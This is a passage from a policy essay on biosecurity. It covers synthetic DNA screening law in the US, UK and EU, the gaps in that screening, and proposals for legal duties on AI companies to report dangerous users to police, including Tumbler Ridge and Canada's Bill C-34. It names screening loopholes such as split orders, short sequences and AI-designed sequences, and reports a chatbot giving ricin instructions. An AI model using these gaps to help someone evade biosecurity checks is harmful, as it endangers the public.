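Not everyone would switch, however. The people in the Wall Street Journal's report asked ChatGPT, although less restrictive models were available. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a refusal, or may not know that open-weight models exist. Skilled and patient attackers, whom several of the Times's experts feared most, are the most likely to switch, so the substitution argument is stronger for them than for novices.

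### How synthesis screening works

An attacker who switches models still needs physical material. One source is synthetic DNA or RNA, which laboratories routinely order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes two events that drew attention to the danger. Scientists rebuilt the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Many suppliers now screen their orders.

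To screen an order, the supplier's software first compares its sequence with a database of genetic sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match is called a sequence of concern. Some programs also grade matches by risk, because dangerous organisms have many genes that serve ordinary cell functions and are harmless by themselves.

The supplier also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared US, British, industry and international guidance and found that all four recommend two tiers of checks. The supplier verifies every customer's name, institution and contact details, and most customers face no further checks. Someone who orders a sequence of concern must also show that they are a genuine researcher with a legitimate use for it. They might supply publications, a government permit,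 or approval from their institution's biosafety officer, who oversees work with dangerous organisms. When the buyer is a reseller, the supplier should make sure that somebody has checked the final user.

These checks involve a lot of judgement. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often write only "research purposes" when asked to explain their purpose. Some highly respected laboratories have no formal approval process, and researchers at established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, which a supplier might find suspicious. Screening can therefore turn away legitimate scientists too, especially those outside rich and well-known institutions.

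If the supplier can't resolve its doubts, it should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it to the police or a designated agency. The supplier doesn't have to establish that the customer is a criminal. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers detect suspicious orders and governments investigate whether a bad actor is behind them.

### Why an order reveals more than a question

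A supplier usually learns more about a customer's intentions from an order than an AI company learns from a question. People can ask a chatbot about a virus for free, in seconds, and for many reasons. A person who orders part of that virus has chosen a sequence, paid for it and given a delivery address. Few people outside research have a reason to do this, and the supplier can ask for evidence of the customer's reason before shipping.

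Still, an order for synthetic DNA or RNA does not prove that the customer plans to make a weapon. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that the overwhelming majority of uses for these materials are beneficial, and that legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens. Most flagged orders are probably innocent. If a customer does intend harm, whether placing the order is a crime depends on how the law treats preparation.

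Synthesis screening also intrudes on fewer people. It affects only those who buy genetic material or the machines that make it, while a classifier scans every user's conversations. This should appeal to civil libertarians, although the customers give up some privacy.

### The law in the US, the UK and the EU

The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026, when a policy known as NSTM-6 replaced a 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.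 Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NSTM-6 also requires the services that screen DNA sequences to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and requires suppliers to report concerns they cannot resolve. The government had already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders in its 2024 framework. NIST, the US standards agency, will set the timelines and procedures for the new reports. Reporting is a condition of selling to federally funded laboratories, so the requirement does not cover suppliers that serve only private customers. Even so, the government has gone further with DNA orders than with chatbots, for which no federal reporting duty existed as of July 2026.

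The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would extend screening to the private market. It would apply to everyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Companies that broke the rules could owe damages of up to $750,000. As introduced, the bill does not expressly require suppliers to report suspicious orders to the police. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress.

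Compulsory screening of DNA synthesis has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA, signed the June 2026 letter urging Congress to require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a think tank, helped organise the letter. Signing it does not mean that the AI executives favour open answers, since their companies also block some.

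Britain relies on voluntary guidance, which the government published in October 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that under this guidance suppliers should verify every customer's identity, ask customers to update their details every 18 months and, for some regulated organisms, obtain proof that the buyer may legally have the sequence. Mehta and Hopkins note that the guidance has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition.

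The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of an EU Biotech Act. The requirement would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers, which could face fines of up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. Until it does, neither the proposal nor the British guidance creates any legal duty, including a duty to report suspicious orders. Many countries have export-control laws, but these punish suppliers only for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a licence.

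### The gaps in screening

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Esvelt also welcomed NSTM-6 but thought some of its key terms were vague. He worried about sequences below the 50-nucleotide limit and about buyers who divide an order among suppliers, none of which would see the whole. To address divided orders, the Senate bill would have suppliers submit information on possible sequences of concern to a shared system, with protections for customers' privacy.

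AI may weaken the sequence check. Software that relies on a list of known dangers can miss a new sequence that does the same harm, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI design tools could soon make list-based screening obsolete. NIST is supposed to test screeners and keep the list current, but its work under the policy depends on funding that Endy considers uncertain.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, but the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. She also noted that scientists can alter organisms without ordering new DNA. Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics.

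Rules also vary from country to country. The International Organization for Standardization has had a technical standard for screening since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country is obliged to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins found no national screening policy in China or India, although some large Chinese suppliers have joined an industry group whose members agree to screen. American rules could have some effect abroad, because US buyers make up about 30% to 40% of the world market and foreign suppliers want to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders.

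Suppliers also have to pay for the checks. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order to check that a customer is legitimate. This is small compared with the harm from an epidemic, but a supplier that skips the checks can charge less than one that does them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if the industry meets that target, up to a fifth of suppliers could omit one of the checks.

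### Why screening and blocking work better together

Supporters of blocking mainly reply that these gaps leave screening too incomplete to replace filters. Wintermute and colleagues object to over-refusal but agree that no single safeguard can substitute for the rest. They list refusals, synthesis screening, oversight by research institutions and the practical difficulty of making a weapon as parts of one defence.

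Two imperfect controls can stop more attackers than either does alone. Suppose blocking stops half of would-be attackers and screening stops 80% of the rest. One in ten then gets past both. The real share would probably be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to get round a filter is also more likely to get round a supplier's checks.

Screening also does little about most poisons. Anyone who wants to replace the filters with controls on materials would have to extend those controls well beyond DNA, to products with many more ordinary buyers.

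Blocking a narrow set of questions can protect the controls on materials. The most dangerous group of questions in BioTIER includes requests for help evading checks on DNA orders. A chatbot that answers them weakens the safeguard that supporters of open answers want to rely on. People who oppose only broad blocking can therefore consistently support refusing these questions. Those who oppose all blocking have to hope that suppliers' checks will work even against customers coached by a chatbot.

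## The case for a legal duty to report users

Refusing a dangerous question does not stop the person who asked it or alert the police. Supporters of a reporting duty want a law requiring AI companies, in specified circumstances, to tell the authorities about users who seem dangerous. Their demand gained force after a mass shooting in Canada that was unrelated to biological weapons.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

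On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. Osman (2026), in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that an automated system at OpenAI had flagged her messages, some of which referred to gun violence, and that employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company instead banned her account in June 2025. It told the police nothing until after the killings, according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

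OpenAI's rule at the time was to involve the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning in the messages. If so, the problem may have been the rule rather than how staff applied it.

Canadian politicians quickly took up the case. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it "looks like" OpenAI could have prevented the killings, and he supported a single national threshold for reporting people who plot or threaten violence. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, attended the meeting and saw "systemic issues" in how OpenAI judged whether a threat was credible and imminent. He said the government would change the law if the company did not change its practices very quickly. Gary Anandasangaree, the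 public safety minister, said OpenAI was co-operating with investigators, but that technology companies in general did too little with the information they held.

Nobody can say whether a report in June would have saved anyone. The police would have received troubling messages at least seven months before the attack, and they would have needed lawful grounds to act on them. It is also easier in hindsight to distinguish this account from those of people who wrote about violence and then hurt nobody. More evidence may come out in court. Osman's outlet, The Logic, reported on 4 December 2026 that a US judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in litigation over the shooting.

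### Why a ban may not be enough

Closing an account protects the company's service from the user but does little to protect anyone else. The police can visit the person, talk to the family, look for weapons and check their own records. An AI company can do none of this, and once it has banned the user it can no longer watch for signs that the danger is growing.

Supporters also object to a private company alone deciding when to report users. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that every AI company has its own policy on when to inform the police. A company that reports often may lose customers who think of their chats as private, while other people suffer most of the harm if it reports rarely. If all companies had to follow the same rule, none would lose customers to competitors that report less, and employees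 who disagreed about a case would have a legal standard to go by, not just company policy.

Laidlaw thinks a reporting law is worth considering, but only a narrow one. If a company has real concerns about a threat to people's safety, she wants the police to look into it even if the threat is not imminent. She called reporting every suspicion "just not workable", because the police could not handle the volume and much of the behaviour would be harmless. Canada considered some kind of police-reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after heavy criticism.

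She also expected that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. That is a problem for supporters, because if Parliament had copied OpenAI's threshold into law in 2024, the company could have read the same messages, reached the same conclusion and broken no law. A new duty would have made a difference in Tumbler Ridge only if it had covered threats that were serious but not imminent. But a duty that broad would also cover many more people who will never hurt anyone.

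### Why biology may strengthen the case

A reporting threshold based on imminence works poorly for biological weapons. Someone who already owns a gun can attack the day he decides to, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon probably needs weeks or months to get materials and learn to handle them. By the time an attack is imminent, the weapon exists, and if the disease is contagious, arresting the attacker after its release does not end the danger. The police would need to hear about him much earlier, when the threat still looks remote.

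An early report would also give the police a crime to investigate. Under the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, anyone who develops or keeps a biological agent as a weapon can go to prison for life (Fortune, 2026). Growing a pathogen to kill people is therefore a serious crime long before anybody falls ill, whereas owning a rifle is often legal until someone fires it at a person.

The size of the possible harm matters too, as it does in the case for blocking. Suppose again that chatbots add a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and that compulsory reports would let the police stop one such attack in ten. On average, the reports then save 10 lives a year:

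1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × 1/10 = 10

Ten lives at 40 years each come to 400 years, or about 3.5 million hours. If each mistaken report wastes 20 hours for the police and the person they investigate, the duty is worth having as long as it produces fewer than about 175,000 mistaken reports a year. If the added chance is one in a million, the limit falls to about 1,750.

Those hours don't include the fear and damage to reputation that a wrongly reported person suffers, or the questions that other people stop asking. Still, OpenAI reportedly knew of "hundreds" of users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons, so a duty limited to those subjects might produce few enough reports for the police to read. The number would grow if more companies looked for such users, or if companies reported every such user to avoid a penalty.

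But the shooting is weaker evidence for reporting biological questions than for reporting messages about violence. OpenAI's staff worried about the Tumbler Ridge shooter because of what she wrote about violence. Most of the people who asked ChatGPT about pathogens and poisons gave no public sign of wanting to hurt anyone. A better parallel is the user who got instructions for making ricin and then wrote about wanting to kill his or her parents. A law that covered threats to life would apply to that user without mentioning biology. To justify reporting people for biological questions alone, supporters have to show that those questions are good evidence of danger.

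### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, with power over social media and large public chatbots. It would not require chatbot companies to report anyone to the police.

Section 48 gives chatbot companies a general duty to act responsibly, which they meet by complying with the sections that follow. Section 49 requires them to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content. The bill's list of seven kinds of harmful content doesn't include weapons or poisons by name. The closest is terrorist or violent extremist content, which includes offering someone skills or expertise for an attack with a political, religious or ideological purpose. Step-by-step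 help for an extremist could therefore count, but the same help for someone who wants to poison a relative probably would not, unless the chatbot also encouraged the violence.

Section 51's crisis measures apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could cause death or serious bodily harm to an individual. The chatbot must then immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user communicate with a person. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), calls this "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge.

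If the ricin user had been in Canada under such a law, ChatGPT would probably have had to break off the conversation when the user wrote about killing the parents, though a court might have to decide whether a wish is an intention. By then ChatGPT had already given the instructions. OpenAI would not have had to warn the parents or call the police, and the user could have ignored the crisis service. Someone who asked only how to make ricin would not have triggered section 51.

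The bill leaves a lot to regulations that the government has not yet written. Sections 50 and 52 require companies to take any further measures those regulations set out for harmful content and for users who express an intention to harm themselves or others. The wording of section 52 seems broad enough that a future government might try to use it to require companies to call the police, but Parliament would then have left a major decision about privacy to a regulation. Regulations will also set the number of users above which a chatbot falls under the law.

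Section 58 is the only chatbot provision that deals directly with the police. Each company must send the Commission a digital safety plan that describes its criteria and process, "if any", for notifying the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version omits the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation, and no version may contain personal information. DLA Piper describes this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics, with no duty to act on an incident.

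Disclosure would still let the public compare companies' thresholds, and a company that notified nobody in a year would have to publish that. But a company with no criteria could apparently comply by stating that it has none.

*Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Osler, says penalties could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for offences such as defying an order of the Commission. Osler adds that the bill would not require companies to search their services for harmful content. But section 51 would require a kind of monitoring in practice, because a chatbot can hardly interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless software checks conversations for such statements.

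Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but said it lacked the reporting requirement her province had asked for. Marc Miller, the minister in charge of the bill, told her the government wanted guidelines on companies' responsibility to report certain content, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The government could issue guidelines sooner than a new law and revise them easily, but they are usually less binding.

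In September Sharma asked for a different measure, a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) reports that Fraser's office replied that existing criminal law already applied to technology companies, and that Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that police and prosecutors would have adequate tools once C-34 passed. That dispute is about what a chatbot tells a user. Such a change would probably not affect a company that failed to report a threat if its chatbot had refused every request.

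The bill is still in the House of Commons. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes several days of debate in October, after which the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Much of the argument has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of online hate.

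Even if Parliament passes the bill early in 2027, the chatbot rules may take much longer to have any effect. Geist quotes Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who cited government estimates that it could take 12 to 18 months or more to set up the regulator and issue rules. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety organisation, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

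### Proposals in the United States

US lawmakers have proposed many rules for chatbots, but few deal with reports to the police. Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals as of 18 March 2026 in their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. The tracker has a code for emergency reports to law enforcement, but none of the 18 bills it describes in detail has that code. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act would have companies report failures of their own systems rather than users.

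A California bill came closer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analysed it in April. The bill covered companion chatbots, which the committee thought could include general products such as ChatGPT. It would apply when a user's statement, read in context, reasonably indicated that he wanted or intended to harm himself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to show a warning and crisis line details. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop answering until a human moderator had read the exchange, decided what to do and recorded the reasons.

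Under the bill, the moderator could suspend the account and notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities", but would not have to do either. The bill would guarantee that a person looked at the case, which any sensible reporting duty needs. In Tumbler Ridge, though, people at OpenAI had already looked at the case and decided not to notify the authorities.

Some US proposals conflict with a reporting duty. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law for states from the privacy organisation EPIC, would prevent companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. A state that wanted both this protection and a reporting duty would have to write an exception for emergencies.

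### Existing duties to report

A reporting duty for AI companies would have precedents. In the United States, online services must report child sexual abuse material, banks must report suspicious transactions, and therapists in most states have some duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act imposes a reporting duty on companies that host users' content. Section 138 of the German criminal code, which covers a list of serious crimes, and section 38B of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 impose reporting duties on everybody.

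| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child sexual abuse law | Online services | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | A national clearing house | Fine of up to $850,000 for the largest services, $1 million if repeated |
| US bank reports | Banks and other financial firms | Suspicion, or reason for it, that a transaction involves crime; for banks, usually $5,000 or more | FinCEN, part of the Treasury | Fines; up to five years in prison if wilful |
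| Therapist's duty (*Tarasoff*) | Mental health professionals | A patient seriously endangers an identifiable person | The victim, the police or both, depending on the state | Damages in a civil lawsuit |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | Information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Police or courts of the member state concerned | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
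| German criminal code, section 138 | Anyone | Credible knowledge of a planned crime on the list, in time to prevent it | The authorities or the person threatened | Up to five years in prison |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 38B | Anyone | Information they know or believe could materially help to prevent terrorism or catch a terrorist | The police | Up to ten years in prison |

### Child sexual abuse material

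The reporting duty that AI companies know best is the US one on child sexual abuse material, because it already applies to them. A service that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. The center received about 20.5 million reports from all sources in 2024.

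The law expressly exempts companies from any duty to monitor users or scan their content for this material, partly because courts might treat a compulsory search as a government search, which normally needs a warrant. Many companies scan anyway, but a company that doesn't look has little to report, so the burden falls most heavily on those that search the most. A duty to report biological threats would have the same weakness. OpenAI already scans every conversation for dangerous biology, and a law that punished it for failing to report what it found would give it a reason to look less closely.

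The comparison with the duty to report child abuse images fails over what triggers a report. Such an image is illegal whatever its owner meant to do with it, and software can match it against a list of known images. But a question about a toxin is usually legal, so a company can't tell from the question alone whether there is anything to report.

The clearing house is worth copying, however. A body with biology specialists could read companies' reports, discard the harmless ones and send the rest to the right police force. A local officer would have trouble knowing what to do with a transcript about protein chemistry.

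### Bank reports

Banks have to report on much weaker evidence. A US bank must report a transaction if it suspects a crime, or has reason to, and it must not tell the customer. Unlike an online service, it also has to run a programme to detect such transactions. Congress protects banks from being sued over their reports. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, by FinCEN's count.

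The bank rule is the only one of the six duties that could easily cover a biological question with no stated threat. A virologist's questions might look odd from an account with no link to science, just as a cash deposit that is normal for a supermarket would look odd from a student. But a bank knows its customer's identity and often their occupation, and it can compare a payment with years of others, while a chatbot company may have only an email address and a few messages. Low thresholds combined with penalties also encourage defensive reporting, in which firms report doubtful cases to protect themselves. Copying the bank rule would produce the flood of reports that Laidlaw wants to avoid.

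The bank model suits suppliers better than chatbot companies, because an order for equipment or ingredients is much more like a bank transaction than a question to a chatbot is.

### The therapist's duty

In 1969 a patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. According to News Arena India, the therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as warning them or calling the police. Most US states now recognise some version of this duty.

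News Arena India applies the same reasoning to AI companies, arguing that whoever has special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it should act. The ricin case fits this well, because the user described a plan and named two victims, and OpenAI may have been the only outsider who knew. The therapist's duty applies in some states even when the killing is not imminent. It also overrides the confidentiality of therapy, which most people would consider more important than the privacy of their chats with an AI.

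A therapist's duty to warn a potential victim is a poor fit for an ordinary biological question. The question names no victim, and an attack on the public may have no specific person to warn. A therapist has also met the patient, can ask what he meant, and is trained to judge the answer, while the company's reviewer has only a transcript.

The Tarasoff case also shows that a report can achieve little by itself. The therapist called the police, but they released the man. A reporting duty for AI companies would save lives only if the police had staff who could assess a biological threat and had the legal power to act on it.

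### Laws on threats to life

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is the closest existing model for the duty that supporters want. It requires companies to report a suspicion that a crime threatening anyone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely, even if the crime is not imminent. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor users. If a company subject to Article 18 had held the Tumbler Ridge messages, it could not have justified failing to report them by citing the lack of an imminent plan, though it could have argued that the messages did not make a crime likely.

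Article 18 may not cover chatbots, though. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as one. A chatbot stores what users type, but mainly to answer them. The EU could settle this by naming chatbots in the law.

Section 138 of the German code has a higher threshold. A person must have credible knowledge that somebody is planning a listed crime, such as murder or the poisoning of water supplies or goods for sale. An employee who reads that a user plans to poison his parents next week may well have such knowledge, but twenty questions about ricin would not be enough. The section could therefore cover the most alarming chats while leaving curious users alone. But it threatens individuals with prison, and it would be strange to place that risk on a junior reviewer who reads hundreds of disturbing conversations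 a day.

Britain's section 38B sets a lower threshold of knowledge but covers only terrorism. A person has to report information that he knows or believes might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism, unless he has a reasonable excuse. Terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A reviewer would therefore have to report an extremist planning to release a pathogen, but not a man who wanted to poison his family for an inheritance, and perhaps not someone who wanted to start an epidemic for no cause.

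### The duty these examples support

The child-protection and bank laws show that governments can make companies report customers on a large scale. The Tarasoff rule, Article 18 and section 138 show that a legal duty can depend on a threat to life. Together, these laws support a duty to report when a user states an intention to harm someone, or when a dangerous request comes with other evidence of a plan, such as a first concrete step like trying to buy the material. The threat would not have to be imminent. Companies would report to a specialist clearing house, would have legal protection for honest mistakes, and would not be required to search for cases.

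Such a duty would have required OpenAI to report the ricin user who wrote about the parents. It would probably not have covered most of the hundreds of others, who asked without giving a reason. It also would not catch a careful attacker who never mentions his purpose. Supporters who want to catch such attackers would have to adopt something like the bank rule and accept that nearly everyone companies reported under it would be innocent.

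## The case against compulsory reports to police

Many opponents of a reporting duty accept that an AI company may sometimes report a user to the police. They object to a law that requires such reports, because a company that fears punishment has reason to read more of its users' conversations and send more of them to the police.

### Regulating answers without watching users

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is willing to let governments regulate what chatbots tell people, and accepts that a law might even block some topics altogether. He considers such regulation "far different" from making companies monitor what users say and report them on weaker evidence. On his view, a government could order ChatGPT to withhold instructions for making ricin without anybody learning who had asked.

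Geist also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots. Technology companies handle people's text messages, emails and stored documents too, so the same rule would presumably reach almost everything anyone writes. A legislature could limit the duty to chatbots, but it would then have to explain why a threat typed into ChatGPT calls for a report when the same threat in an online document does not. Some of this expansion has already happened in the EU, where Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers companies that store users' documents.

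Geist's objection to monitoring is weaker where a company already monitors. OpenAI's software had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter and its staff had discussed her, so a duty to report what staff had already read would have required no new surveillance. Geist concedes that, in hindsight, reporting her would have done more good than banning her. But he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and he fears that a lower threshold for reporting would expose harmless people to police investigations.

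### What a company can't see

Robert Diab, the law professor who thought Canada's existing criminal law adequate, argues that AI companies know too little about their users to judge them. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, he points out that even health professionals find threat assessment hard. They consider a patient's intent and capability, psychiatric and criminal history, and access to weapons. A company has only "fragments of language" from people who may be writing crime novels, playing games or venting.

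In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew far more about the shooter than OpenAI did. They had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had seized firearms from the household and returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. Diab therefore doubts that the lack of a report from OpenAI was the main failure.

But those facts also give supporters an argument. OpenAI had the chats but not the history. The police had the history, and a report would have given them the chats too. A report would achieve less with a would-be poisoner who had never come to police attention, because officers would start with little except the transcript.

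Diab also considers a clearing house with trained assessors, which he thinks could reduce over-reporting and make someone accountable for the decisions. But it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and its staff would get the same fragments. They could add context by checking police records, though the clearing house would then hold files on many people who had done nothing wrong.

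### Why penalties encourage over-reporting

A company that can be fined for failing to report a user has a reason to report doubtful cases. Suppose one flagged user in 10,000 goes on to hurt somebody, and the fine for not reporting him is $10 million. Each unreported user then costs the company an average of $1,000. If a report takes $50 of staff time, the cheapest policy is to report all 10,000. A fair reporting duty would need to include legal protection for honest mistakes, but that protection makes the problem worse by removing one of the few deterrents to bad reports.

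The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that the unclear duties and heavy fines in Bill C-34 would push companies to "retain more, monitor more, disclose more" (Hannaford, 2026). Luke Neilson, the group's vice president, writes in the Epoch Times that companies may send "false positives" to the police as a precaution.

Section 51 of the bill, on crisis services, directs the user to a service and doesn't require the company to send anything to anyone. Hannaford misreads it when he suggests that it could send conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but he is right that companies would have to scan conversations to comply.

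The group has better grounds for concern about section 17 of the Canadian House of Commons bill. It requires the new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP of content that creates reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, even if the risk is not imminent. The guidelines are only advice, and section 18 requires the Commission to consider privacy and free expression when it writes them. But the Commission could fine the same companies for other failures, so a cautious company would probably treat the guidelines as rules.

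### The evidence for a chilling effect

Diab expects people who fear a police report to stop using chatbots to think through difficult emotions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, has similar worries about police demands for chat logs. Its examples include people asking how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive relationship (EFF, 2025). EFF wants police to get a warrant before they see such conversations, but a reporting duty would give police some of them before a judge was involved.

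The best-known evidence of a chilling effect comes from Wikipedia readership after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, including biological weapons. Monthly views had climbed to about 3 million just before the revelations, but fell to about 2.2 million within two months, and the upward trend did not resume. Less sensitive articles that Penney used for comparison showed no similar break.

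Some of that fall may have had other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high just before the revelations. Page views also can't show why a reader stayed away.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms with high ratings fell after June 2013, by roughly 2% in an early version of the paper. The data came from Google's index of relative popularity, which does not count individual searches, and some users may have switched to another search engine.

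Both studies found that people reacted, but to very different degrees. They also concern secret surveillance of almost everybody. A narrow reporting duty would be public and would apply to stated threats, so it might frighten fewer people. But many users would hear only that ChatGPT now reports people to the police.

Whether a reporting duty does more harm than good depends on how many questions it leads people to give up and how likely an attack is. In the earlier estimate, reports saved about 3.5 million hours of life a year if chatbots added a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a massive attack. If someone loses five minutes for each abandoned question, the duty is worthwhile until people give up about 42 million questions a year. If the added chance is one in a million, the limit is about 420,000. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models every day, according to *Applying Federal Digital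 Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), so even slight reluctance to ask questions could push the number abandoned past the lower limit.

Lost time is also a poor measure of some of the harm that compulsory reporting could do. A man who has violent thoughts and is afraid to mention them to a chatbot may never see the crisis line it would have shown him. A careful attacker could avoid being reported by switching to an open-weight model.

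### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to read private messages. But the amendment restricts only the government. Lexipol's *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?* explains that the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Jacobsen* lets officers examine what a private party has already found, provided they go no further than that party did. If OpenAI chooses to scan its users' chats and sends the police a message that its staff have read, the police can normally read that message too.

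A search that the government compels may lose this exemption. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed them to test in some other cases. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them. It upheld both kinds of test as reasonable for railway safety. A compelled search can therefore be legal if a court finds it reasonable.

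A duty to report is easier to defend than a duty to search, and the US law on child sexual abuse material imposes only a duty to report. In Wisconsin, Andreas Rauch Sharak faced 15 counts of possessing such material after Google flagged files in his account. He argued that the federal reporting laws had turned Google into an agent of the government (court opinion, FindLaw). In February 2026 the state's supreme court unanimously rejected his claim that Google had violated his rights (The Law Reporters, *Wisconsin Supreme Court*, 2026).

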